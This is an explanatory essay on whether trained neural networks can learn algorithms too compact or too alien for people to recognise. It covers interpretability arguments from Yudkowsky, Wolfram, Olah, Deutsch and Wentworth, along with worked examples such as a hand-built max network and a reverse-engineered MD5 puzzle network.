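# Whether neural networks can learn algorithms too simple or too alien for people to recognise as solutions

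## What it means to recognise a learned algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An automatic process called training sets these numbers, and the trained network can then translate a text or predict the shape of a protein, although no person has written down the steps. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out every weight and still not know how the network reaches its answers. Training may find some procedures so short, or based on such unfamiliar ideas, that people would not recognise them as solutions even if they could see every weight. Whether that happens depends first on what it means to recognise a procedure as a solution.

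### Networks and training

The units of a network are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation, which the next layer takes as input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

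The usual method of training is gradient descent. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, w, which starts at 1. A training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6. The output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is −16, so raising w will lower the error. Raising w by 0.05 times the size of the slope takes it to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. The next step takes w to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3. The programmer supplied an example, a measure of error and a rule for taking steps, but not the value 3. Training a large network uses the same procedure on billions of weights at once.

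A network's learned algorithm is the step-by-step procedure that its weights carry out, as distinct from the task it was trained on. The measure of error used in training depends only on the network's outputs, so any procedure that gives the right answers on the examples satisfies it equally well. Programmers influence which procedure the network learns by choosing its layout and training examples, but they do not specify the procedure. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result.

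### How weights encode a procedure

Picking the larger of two numbers makes a convenient example, because one line of algebra does it:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

If a is larger than b, the difference a − b is the amount by which a exceeds b, and adding it to b gives a. If a is smaller, the difference is negative, ReLU turns it into zero, and the result is b. With a = 5 and b = 3, the formula gives 3 + 2 = 5. With a = 2 and b = 3, it gives 3 + 0 = 3.

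This formula is not yet a network, because everything in a hidden layer has to pass through ReLU and the bare b does not. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Ruess, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) replaces b with ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), which equals b whether b is positive or negative. The network then has three hidden units.

| Hidden unit | Activation for a = 5, b = 3 | Activation for a = 2, b = 3 | Weight in the output |
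|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a − b) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(b) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ReLU(−b) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Output | 5 | 3 | |

A file storing this network would contain nine weights: 1 and −1 for the first unit, 0 and 1 for the second, 0 and −1 for the third, and 1, 1 and −1 for the output. All the biases are zero. Gradient descent would be unlikely to find such tidy weights, because infinitely many other combinations compute the same function. For example, the first unit could have incoming weights of 0.4 and −0.4 and an outgoing weight of 2.5.

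Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out a network's learned algorithm from its weights and activations. They look for features, which are properties of the input or the computation that the network represents in its activations, such as the excess of a over b. They also look for circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out an identifiable piece of the computation. Sharkey and colleagues divide the job into breaking the network into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposals.

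### Stages of recognition

Recognising an algorithm means seeing that it solves the problem and why. A person may recognise it at different points, and much confusion comes from not saying which point is meant.

Recognition is most demanding before the procedure runs, when the person must judge from the design alone whether it would work. Recognition from the weights is less demanding because the person can inspect every parameter, feed in inputs and watch the activations, though nobody explains them. Recognition after an explanation is the least demanding, since someone else names the intermediate steps and supplies any missing background. The explanation must be faithful, meaning that its intermediate steps match the network's own. For example, "It puts the two numbers in order and takes the higher one" predicts every output of the nine-weight network but doesn't describe how the network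 computes them.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives an example of failure at the earliest of these stages. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would understand why running river water over nearby surfaces might help. The same person would not recognise an air conditioner as a clever solution from a sketch alone, without a working machine or an explanation. An air conditioner compresses a refrigerant, which heats up and releases heat outdoors. The refrigerant then expands and becomes cold enough to absorb heat from the room. Someone who doesn't know the law relating pressure to temperature would see only a pump and some pipes. Yudkowsky used the example again in *AGI Ruin* (2022), this time set in the 13th century, and stressed that the design shown could be complete and correct.

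The air conditioner illustrates what Yudkowsky calls strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent has this property, relative to us, when it knows facts that we do not and can use them to form strategies "that we wouldn't be able to recognize in advance as successful". This goes beyond ordinary unpredictability, such as that of the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody who plays worse chess than Deep Blue can predict its every move, but a spectator may still see afterwards why a move was good. The property also depends on the domain. A person can know all the basic strategies in tic-tac-toe, so even a perfect player cannot surprise them with a new one.

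The words "in advance" limit that definition to recognition before the procedure runs. The householder who could not read the sketch would feel the cold air once the air conditioner was on, and could presumably learn the law about gases from a teacher, so the concept was only unfamiliar. An alien concept would be one that matters to a network's computation and that people cannot come to understand at all.

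### Accepting a solution without recognising it

A householder who feels cold air coming from a machine has a reason to accept that it works, but this is not recognition, because the householder still has no idea why it works. The same is true of good test results on a network and, less obviously, of a mathematical proof that the network works.

Work on the maximum of more than two numbers shows that people can prove a network correct without recognising its method. A network can find the largest of four numbers with two hidden layers, or of eight with three, by comparing numbers in pairs and then comparing the winners. Mathematicians had conjectured that no shallower network could compute the maximum exactly, but a construction for five numbers with two hidden layers disproved this. Ruess and colleagues then showed that two hidden layers suffice for up to twelve numbers. They chose a family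 of candidate terms, used a computer to solve in exact fractions the linear equations that make a weighted sum of those terms equal the maximum, and checked the result with a separate program. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different formulas for five to eight numbers. Their system for eight had 21,953 constraints on 193,623 variables.

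Neither team used gradient descent, so these are not learned algorithms, but the reader is in the same position. The reader can understand why a solution to the equations must give a correct network, and be certain that the network always returns the largest number, without knowing why these particular fractions work.

*A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) now provides an explanation for six numbers, also starting from a formula found by computer search. The formula places the numbers on the corners of a hexagon and takes the larger of the two numbers on each edge. Twelve times the overall maximum, M, equals twice the sum of these six edge values plus 39 other terms, each an absolute value with a plus or minus sign. The proof rotates the hexagon until the largest number is at a chosen corner. The two edges that meet there have the value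 M, and each of the other four falls short of M by some gap (possibly zero). Twice the sum of the edge values is therefore 12M minus twice the sum of the four gaps. The 39 other terms mostly cancel and add up to exactly twice the sum of the gaps, so the total is 12M.

Every cancellation is short enough to check by hand, so a reader who works through them recognises the solution once it has been explained, but would have had no realistic chance of recognising it from the weights. Myrisiotis knows of no such short proof for seven numbers or more, where the networks are certain to be correct but remain unexplained for now.

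### Why recognition fails

Somebody who studies a set of weights and sees no solution in it may be up against quite different obstacles.

A procedure may be too short to include the reasoning behind it. A compact procedure takes few parameters, instructions or bits to write down, and it is often short because it omits everything that would help a reader understand it. For example, the nine weights that compute the larger of two numbers don't indicate that a − b is the amount by which a exceeds b. Restoring the missing steps makes such a procedure recognisable.

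Unfamiliar concepts are a separate obstacle to recognising an algorithm. The standard example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone who doesn't know the law of physics it relies on. Adding detail to the sketch would not help them understand it, but teaching them the law would. A concept would count as alien if no amount of teaching could make people understand it.

A procedure may also be hard to recognise because it has millions of steps, even if a schoolchild could follow each one. Time helps, as does software that merges and summarises steps.

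Finally, there may be no compact procedure to recognise. Suppose a network is trained to return the telephone number for each name in a city directory. No rule connects the names with the numbers, so the shortest description of what the network does is about as long as the directory. Real tasks are seldom this irregular, but parts of them may be. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identify a fish partly by the fingers of the fisherman holding it, and a network could owe much of its accuracy to many such incidental correlations.

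All four obstacles look the same to the person reading the network's weights, who sees a page of meaningless decimals. Writers who disagree about learned algorithms mostly disagree about which obstacle is most common. Some think that certain learned algorithms are beyond human recognition, others that researchers can make learned algorithms understandable, and others that there is often no compact algorithm to find.

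### Unreadable weights with a familiar algorithm inside

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that the matrices of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, are opaque, and that what lies behind them is very likely alien. A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows that the first claim can be true without the second.

Jane Street published a neural network with all its weights and asked readers to work out what it did. Staff had designed it by hand, using whole-number weights. It returned 0 for almost every input. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a solver's write-up, it had 2,721 layers of weights and accepted up to 55 characters of text.

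The firm's account follows a university student, Alex, who began with the last two layers and could read them. They compared 16 numbers, one by one, with 16 stored values. For each number v and stored value x, three units fed the sum

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

which for whole numbers is 1 when v equals x and 0 otherwise. (If v is one too high, for instance, the sum is 0 − 2 + 2.) The final unit added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it gave a positive output only if all 16 matched. This was recognition from the weights.

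He spent hours tracing connections through the rest of the network but found no circuit he could understand. He then converted the network into a system of equations and inequalities for a solver and merged redundant units, reducing them from about 2 million to 75,000, but the solver still ran without finishing. A different kind of solver reduced the problem to 20,000 variables but could get no further.

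Alex then stopped reading weights and thought about the person who had made them. He reasoned that a puzzle has to be solvable and that an interesting one would resist brute force, which suggested a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hash functions, which turn any text into a fixed-length number, have this property. The widths of the layers repeated in 32 identical blocks, and when he asked ChatGPT about common hash functions, he learned that many work in 32 blocks. He ran several of them on sample texts and compared the results with the activations near the end of the network. The activations matched the results of MD5, a published function familiar to most programmers.

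Tests had by this point convinced Alex that the network computed MD5, but it failed to do so for inputs longer than 32 characters. To find out why, he ran a written-out version of the algorithm, recorded the values of each variable, and searched the network's blocks for units with the same values. He could then match the network to the algorithm piece by piece and trace the fault to the first seven layers, which stored the length of the text in the wrong form. Jane Street's designers had not known about the bug. Alex now had a faithful explanation of a good part of the network, but he had relied on the written algorithm to find it.

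None of this work was necessary to win, because the last two layers contained the target hash and a solver could try pairs of English words until one produced it. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reports the answer, "bitter lesson", using a method that skipped the other 2,719 layers. A person can find the right answer and confirm it by running the network while recognising almost nothing of the algorithm.

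The network in this case was unreadable because of its size. Every step of MD5 is ordinary arithmetic and logic, so unreadable weights are not evidence of alien concepts. It is harder to tell how often an unreadable trained network implements something equally familiar, because Alex's decisive step was to guess what a human designer intended. Gradient descent has no intentions to guess, and the algorithm it finds may be unpublished.

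## The case that some learned algorithms are beyond human recognition

Several writers expect, for different reasons, that the algorithms networks learn will be harder to recognise than the MD5 hidden in the Jane Street puzzle. Some of their arguments, if sound, would show that people cannot recognise certain solutions, while others show only that people have not done so yet.

### Concepts that may not translate

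In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called the contents of GPT-3 alien, meaning that they were very likely "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking". If he is right, people would fail to recognise GPT-3's algorithms even after an explanation. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) raises the same worry by asking whether an advanced AI's concepts might be incommensurable with ours. Critics of the AI companies are no longer the only people who use the word "alien". Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, titled an essay on reasoning models *An Alien Mind*.

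Yudkowsky argues from three premises that networks trained on human writing will, by default, work in ways that are not human. First, training measures a network's outputs, and nobody knows how to use it to give the network a chosen internal property. Second, text does not directly show a network the thought processes that produced it. Third, a network that predicts text must predict many different writers, which is a different task from being any one of them.

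Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) defend the last premise with a thought experiment in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An actress learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. Doing this doesn't make her drunk, and her predictions would get worse if it did. People can predict an angry friend by letting part of themselves be angry, because both have the same kind of brain, but a language model starts with nothing that resembles the people it has to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares add that efficient reasoning about an uncertain event usually keeps track of many possibilities and seldom looks like a detailed simulation of the event.

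The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts the conclusion. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that developers begin by training models on a vast amount of human content, which plausibly gives them many human-like representations. The models also need to understand very early what people mean by "honesty" or "helpfulness".

The thought experiment about the actress doesn't answer this objection. She stays sober, but she has to know what drunkenness is, and a faithful explanation of her predictions would mention it. The thought experiment gives a reason to doubt that a model feels or wants what its words express, but no reason to think that it lacks the concepts. The point about efficient reasoning is a better reply, because a model could combine an ordinary concept of drunkenness with thousands of other quantities in a procedure that no person would think of.

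*AGI Ruin* also contains an argument that seems to favour Carlsmith. Yudkowsky writes that questions about what the environment is like have close to a single answer, and that training corrects a network whose predictions are wrong. He adds that a relatively simple core structure explains why intelligent machines work at all. A person and a network that learn about the same world should then share many beliefs, and perhaps concepts, as supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis expect. Yudkowsky could reply that the same facts allow more than one vocabulary. For example, one physicist may describe a gas by the motions of its molecules and another by its pressure and temperature. But physicists learned to translate between these descriptions, so the example is better evidence that a network's concepts could be unfamiliar than that they could be alien.

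In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a case in which researchers looked inside a language model and found ordinary human concepts. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. Researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce had recorded which words and sentences most strongly activated each position in the model, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. The summaries for the positions most active on the word "bigger" mentioned the 9/11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

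Yudkowsky applauded Transluce's demonstration but thinks it was a very small step. Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained what every number in their program meant, whereas Transluce knew only some associations for each position. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be. They say they once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field and would do so again.

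That advice makes sense if people do not yet understand these networks but might. It fits less well with the claim that the networks' contents would not translate into terms people understand. That claim is still a prediction about what researchers will find. The direct evidence for it is mostly that nobody can yet explain how large models work, but the same was once true of the Jane Street network.

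### Programs that happen to work

Stephen Wolfram, who has studied very simple programs since the early 1980s, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion without relying on alien concepts. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he replaces neural networks with systems simple enough to draw in full, trains them, and looks at what they learned.

Wolfram starts with the cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that produces a new row at each step. In the simplest kind, a fixed rule determines the colour of each new cell from the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Wolfram's version, which he calls a rule array, allows a choice of two rules at every position in every row. These choices correspond to a network's weights.

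In one experiment, each position in an array used either rule 4 or rule 146 in Wolfram's numbering. Rule 4 makes a new cell black only if the cell above it is black and both of that cell's neighbours are white. Rule 146 makes it black if all three cells above are black, or if the middle one is white and exactly one of its neighbours is black. The task was to find an array in which a single black cell produces a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. Wolfram's training procedure switches the rule at one random position, runs the array again, and keeps the change unless the result is worse. It easily found solutions, which differed between runs. A few were simple, but most produced complicated patterns that died out after 50 steps for no apparent reason.

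A person can solve the same problem with a single well-placed use of rule 146. Under rule 4, a lone black cell reproduces itself in the next row, so it persists indefinitely in an array filled with rule 4. Rule 146 turns a lone black cell white. If it replaces rule 4 at the one position where the cell should disappear, the pattern ends there, because both rules leave an empty row empty. Wolfram notes that random changes normally miss this kind of solution.

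He also trained rule arrays to compute a function of x that jumps between 0 and 1, using the position of a black cell to represent each number. After 50,000 random changes, the array came close to the right answers, again without any mechanism that he could identify.

His experiments with logic functions compare compact solutions with readable ones. The arrays combined two operations, AND (black if both inputs are black) and XOR (black if exactly one is). One target was the function behind his rule 30, which takes three cells p, q and r:

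p XOR q XOR r XOR (q AND r)

The function returns the colour of p, reversed if q or r is black. Wolfram turned the formula for this function into an array step by step, and a reader who has the formula alongside can follow what each part does. He then used a solver to find the smallest possible arrays for the same function. There are two, and neither has any obvious structure that shows how it works or even which function it computes, though anybody can confirm that such an array is correct by testing all eight possible inputs. The readable array is considerably larger than the smallest arrays and the ones he found by random changes.

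Wolfram explains these results by computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to carry out essentially every step. Finding the day of the week 1,000 days from now, by contrast, doesn't require counting through them all, because 1,000 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 6, so it will be the same weekday as six days from now.

The argument starts from the observation that even very simple programs often behave in complicated, irreducible ways. Training keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone could understand it, so it will usually settle on one of these complicated programs. There is no short explanation of why an irreducible program succeeds, except that its steps lead to the right result. Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's particular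 pattern is which stones were available.

One weakness in Wolfram's argument is that a process can be irreducible and still have an explanation. Nobody knows a way to obtain the MD5 hash of a text without doing the computation, yet programmers understand how the algorithm works and why its designers scrambled the text as they did. Wolfram could answer that MD5's designers put each step there for a reason, while his trained arrays had no such designers.

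The results also depend on how the search works. Wolfram tried a version of the 30-step survival problem in which he tested every possible single change and always made the best one. Starting from a uniform array, this method found a solution that he calls "mechanical". Gradient descent also estimates which changes will help most, so it may resemble this method more than it resembles random changes. But the method got stuck from almost every starting point when Wolfram used it to learn the jumping function. An ordinary ReLU network of about 100 parameters did learn that function, and its intermediate values also looked very complicated to him.

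Wolfram does allow that every irreducible process contains what he calls pockets of reducibility, where simple laws hold. His example is the gas laws, which work even though nobody can follow the individual molecules. But he doubts that such pockets in a trained network would reveal how it processes information. *The limited upside of interpretability* applies the same reasoning to advanced AI agents and reaches a slightly more hopeful conclusion. It argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in its exact environment, but that coarse models have a realistic chance of making robust, if limited, predictions.

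If Wolfram is right about his arrays, neither people nor a more intelligent reader could recognise why they work, because there is no further reason to find. But he has not proved that the arrays are irreducible. His evidence is mostly how they look and how they respond to small changes, which shows only that he did not find a mechanism.

### Descriptions too large for one person

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, base their case on model size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and they think an explanation people can work with should ideally fit in short-term memory, which they put at about a paragraph or less than a kilobyte. Going from a terabyte to a kilobyte is a billionfold reduction. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a vastly smaller model in the first place. A shorter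 description would also lose the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and risks often arise. They conclude that a complete step-by-step account of a large model's reasoning is probably out of reach.

The case that some learned algorithms are beyond human recognition draws partly on examples from outside computing. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and a driver often cannot say why she chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences contributed. The case also draws on a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

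A network's size is a poor guide to the length of its algorithm. The Jane Street network was enormous, but the algorithm it computed, MD5, can be written out in a page or two. However, that network carried out a single procedure, while a large language model also has to store an enormous number of separate facts, which can't be condensed into a short description.

A more serious objection is that nobody needs to hold the whole explanation in mind at once. Hubinger (2019) reports in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah, an interpretability researcher, imagines translating a neural network into computer code that people can read. Olah accepts that the code might be as long as the kernel of the Linux operating system, but thinks it could be faithful to the network. Programmers understand software of that length by reading one part at a time, even though none of them could explain all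 of it in a paragraph.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would reply that even a network's individual parts have proved hard to interpret. In 2021 researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a unit in the language model BERT and found a clear pattern, which disappeared when they used a different set of texts. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did a single task. They found units that seemed responsible, but these performed less well when the task's format changed slightly. By March 2025 Google DeepMind had given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations so that only a few features are active at a time. The method had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

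These failures show that researchers have not explained large models, but they are weak evidence about whether anyone could. The argument from size supports only a narrow claim, that no person can hold a complete description of a terabyte model in mind at once. This does not show that the model contains alien concepts, because the same is true of a telephone directory.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's own alternative, representation engineering, also relies on concepts that people have. This involves finding patterns of activity across many units that correspond to some characteristic, then strengthening or weakening them. They report using it to make models more honest. A partial explanation can also be useful for science. In the April 2025 essay that they criticise, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He wrote that people often struggle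 to understand the patterns AI systems predict in DNA and protein data, and that recent papers showed interpretability could help. Explaining one such pattern does not require describing the whole model.

### Olah's curve

Olah's hopes for readable code do not extend to models of unlimited ability. Hubinger, who cautions that he is giving his own interpretation of Olah's views, describes a graph of a model's interpretability against its strength. The curve starts high because a very simple model, such as a linear regression, has only a few coefficients, each with a plain meaning. According to Olah, it then falls because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused substitutes.

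As models gain capacity, they replace the substitutes with clearer concepts and become easier to interpret. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected interpretability to keep improving until models reached roughly human ability, then to fall as they moved on to concepts that were "still crisp but now quite alien".

The argument therefore assumes that a model's concepts improve with its ability, and that human concepts are only one stage in that improvement. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks alien concepts were probably already present in GPT-3. In Olah's original account, a model well below human ability would be hard to interpret because its concepts were confused, and a better model could be easier to interpret.

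Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that the first dip exists in language models. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* reproduces an exchange in which he points out that small image models are very hard to interpret, while one-layer transformers (the smallest versions of the design behind modern language models) are easier to interpret than large ones. The post's initial reply is that this might still fit the curve, because one-layer transformers could be on the high part before the dip, and even the largest language models of the time might not yet have come out of it. But then almost any result except a very strong model that is easy to interpret would fit the curve.

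In a comment on the same post, Olah asked people not to take the graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition, based on a handful of informal observations of image models. For example, a model with no hidden layer that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Larger models seemed to become gradually easier to understand.

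Olah also listed other possible explanations. Weaker models might have memorised more of their training examples, the pattern might be peculiar to vision, or superposition might be responsible. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Olah suspected a mixture of causes in image models and thought superposition was the main one in language models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, cited in a further comment, casts doubt on the rise even where Olah first noticed it.

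The case for the final fall depends on which explanation is right. Larger image models may have been easier to read because their concepts were better, in which case it is reasonable to ask what happens when the concepts become better than ours. If they were easier to read because they had less superposition, their readability isn't evidence of the quality of their concepts, and the prediction loses most of its support. Olah was extrapolating beyond every model he had studied, so he had no direct observations of the fall. It is also unclear where human ability lies on the graph, because a model can surpass people at some tasks while failing at others.

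Hubinger has a different objection to the final fall, which he thinks appears only because the graph assumes an unaided human reader. With an "amplified" overseer, a person assisted by AI, interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high value. But the person would recognise the solution only if the AI assistants could teach them the model's concepts, which would mean the concepts were merely unfamiliar. A person who has to take the assistants' word for it has accepted the solution without recognising it, though the assistants may recognise it.

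## The case that learned algorithms can be made understandable

Optimists about interpretability expect that, with good teaching, people could learn all or nearly all of a network's concepts. Some think people can learn any concept that another thinker can use. Others think networks and people will end up with much the same concepts because both learn about the same world.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

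*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) states the optimistic position most exactly. C_M is the set of concepts a machine understands, and C_H is the set a human interpreter understands. Concepts in both sets need no translation. The interpreter lacks the machine's other concepts, C_M \ C_H, but could acquire some of them through effort, a translation or a good explanation. The ones nobody could acquire are the alien concepts, C_A.

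In this notation, the physics behind the air conditioner was in neither the medieval householder's C_H nor C_A. The dispute is about the size of C_A, and an unreadable network is at most evidence that C_M \ C_H is large.

The strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important about how an intelligence behaves, if it has "implicit explanatory knowledge" and falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak principle covers only most of the important behaviour.

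Someone can describe a pendulum's motion by recording its position at thousands of moments, or by storing one equation and the starting conditions and calculating the positions from them. The phrase "implicit explanatory knowledge" reflects the view that a network which correctly predicts positions it has never seen has captured some of the regularity the equation describes, so its internal steps contain something like an explanation. Researchers have found real algorithms in some small networks, including ones that do clock arithmetic, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that other networks may memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

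This gives interpretability researchers something to look for, but it doesn't show that people could understand it once found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zipped document is compressed but not obviously easier to understand than the original.

They present the principle as a conjecture and say that they offer no arguments for its truth. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form, because researchers could hardly make progress if most of a model's important concepts were alien. That is a good reason to investigate the principle, but it is not evidence that the principle is true.

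Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the "explanatory complexity class" undefined. The idea is that two intelligences in the same class could understand each other, much as two computers of the same kind can run each other's programs. Until someone defines the class, a defender of the principle could answer any counterexample by placing the network in a higher one. The weak form of the principle also needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variation in behaviour that an explanation accounts for, but an explanation could account for 99% of it and still miss a rare input that makes the model do something dangerous.

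### People as universal explainers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken their principle to the ideas of David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch claims that people can explain anything that has an explanation. He thinks people are universal in a similar way to a universal computer, which can run any program if it has enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop, for example, can play chess or simulate a different laptop without any new kind of part.

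In *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch begins with hardware, arguing that a brain can run any program, so its only limits are speed and memory. Because of these limits, some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take a person longer than the age of the universe to solve. But Deutsch argues that if somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage from Deutsch's book about how people have extended their abilities with pencil and paper for centuries.

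The astrophysicist Martin Rees disagrees. He thinks some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replies that if a concept did need special hardware, that hardware would still be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could calculate the signals that the missing piece of brain would have sent. A person with the device could then grasp the concept.

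Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. This argument is inconclusive, since people have learned a good deal about black holes anyway.

Deutsch's own remarks about apes are a bigger problem for his argument. In the interview he guesses that an ape's brain could run a fully human mind, although installing one would require intricate changes to its neurons. If so, an ape's hardware doesn't prevent it from understanding quantum theory either, yet no ape will ever learn the theory from a teacher. The argument from hardware therefore cannot show that people will understand a network's concepts if they are taught them. People might need changes as drastic as the ape's, and it is unclear whether the result would count as human understanding.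 Deutsch also needs the claim that the human mind, as software, can already understand any explanation. The analogy with computers makes that claim attractive but does not prove it.

Carrying out a procedure is also different from understanding it. One commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives the example of the Ackermann function, whose values soon become too large to write out. With an endless notebook and endless time, the commenter could probably compute one, but this would have little to do with understanding it. Likewise, anybody can work through the nine-weight network for the larger of two numbers with a pencil and get the right answer without seeing why it is right. Universality in the computer scientist's sense guarantees that a patient person could run any learned algorithm by hand, but not that they would recognise it.

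### Natural abstractions

The other main argument for optimism, the natural abstraction hypothesis, relies much less on people's mental abilities. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that the structure of the world pushes many different learners towards the same summaries of it.

Suppose a gear with 20 teeth drives a gear with 40. An exact description of the first gear, X, would give the position of every atom. To predict what the second gear does, Y, an engineer needs only the angle through which the first one turns. If it turns 90 degrees, the second turns 45. The angle is a summary, f(X), and it is a good one because the other details add almost nothing to the prediction:

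P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

The left side is the probability of Y given everything about the first gear, and the right side is the probability given only its angle. The two are nearly equal because the jiggling of atoms averages out before it affects anything at a distance. The angle also helps predict the rest of the machine, so any person or network with limited memory would benefit from keeping track of it.

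On this view, a network's concepts may be unfamiliar but will seldom be alien. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they would form one in their first snowy winter. Similarly, a network trained on data that nobody has studied could learn concepts that are new to people but understandable to them. The hypothesis allows for an exception, since a machine with vastly more hardware than a brain might use summaries too big for a brain to hold.

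A good summary also depends on what the learner can observe and is trying to predict. A mechanic predicting when the gear will crack needs to know about flaws in the metal, which the angle leaves out. Some supporters therefore claim only that the world has a small number of useful summaries, so a network and a person will often use the same ones. Researchers have measured similarities between the internal representations of different networks, but most of those networks learned from photographs and text that people produced, which could explain the similarities.

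### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) looks for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would turn them into Yudkowsky's. He compares two people to two copies of a program that differ in a single number, which can change many of the results. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. When Wentworth assumes the hypothesis fails, he reaches most of Yudkowsky's other conclusions, and a 99% probability of doom seems reasonable to him. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

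Wentworth describes an extreme version of the failure, in which a faithful translation of a human concept into an AI's internal language might be too long to fit inside the AI. Interpretability research would then find, at best, weak correlations that break down in new situations, and better tools would not fix this. He calls this version oversimplified. The more realistic worry is that a translation exists but is long, so developers would need great precision to put the concept into the AI.

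Yudkowsky's reply, in the comments, is milder than *AGI Ruin*. He expects an AI's concepts to match human ones to some extent when they serve only to predict the natural world, and he would not be surprised to find that it has distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects a worse match for concepts about what the AI can do, and the worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. His example is the concept "easy to understand", which an AI that never experiences effort might lack. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, so the mismatch worries him.

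He also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably give an AI any goal that its builders intend. Wentworth doubted that guess, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either. They still disagree about how far natural abstractions extend, and in particular whether they include reflective concepts. Another commenter argued that they may include at least human values, because values affect what people do, so an AI that predicts people efficiently should represent those values somewhere. The same could be true of the concept "easy to understand", since a model that predicts a student's mistakes has to represent what students find hard.

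If that argument is right, an AI will have the concepts it needs to describe people, but it may not use them to think about its own problems. Much of the exchange is about translating human concepts into the machine's language, whereas recognising a learned algorithm requires translating the machine's concepts into ours. An adult can understand everything a toddler means by "heavy" while using ideas about mass and force that the toddler cannot follow. Similarly, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's notation, the machine's concepts (C_M) could include all human concepts (C_H) and still contain many alien ones. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, translation should be easier in both directions, because the hypothesis limits how far the two sets can differ. But evidence that a model has a good concept of honesty supports only the claim that human concepts can be translated into the machine's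 language.

### A target date

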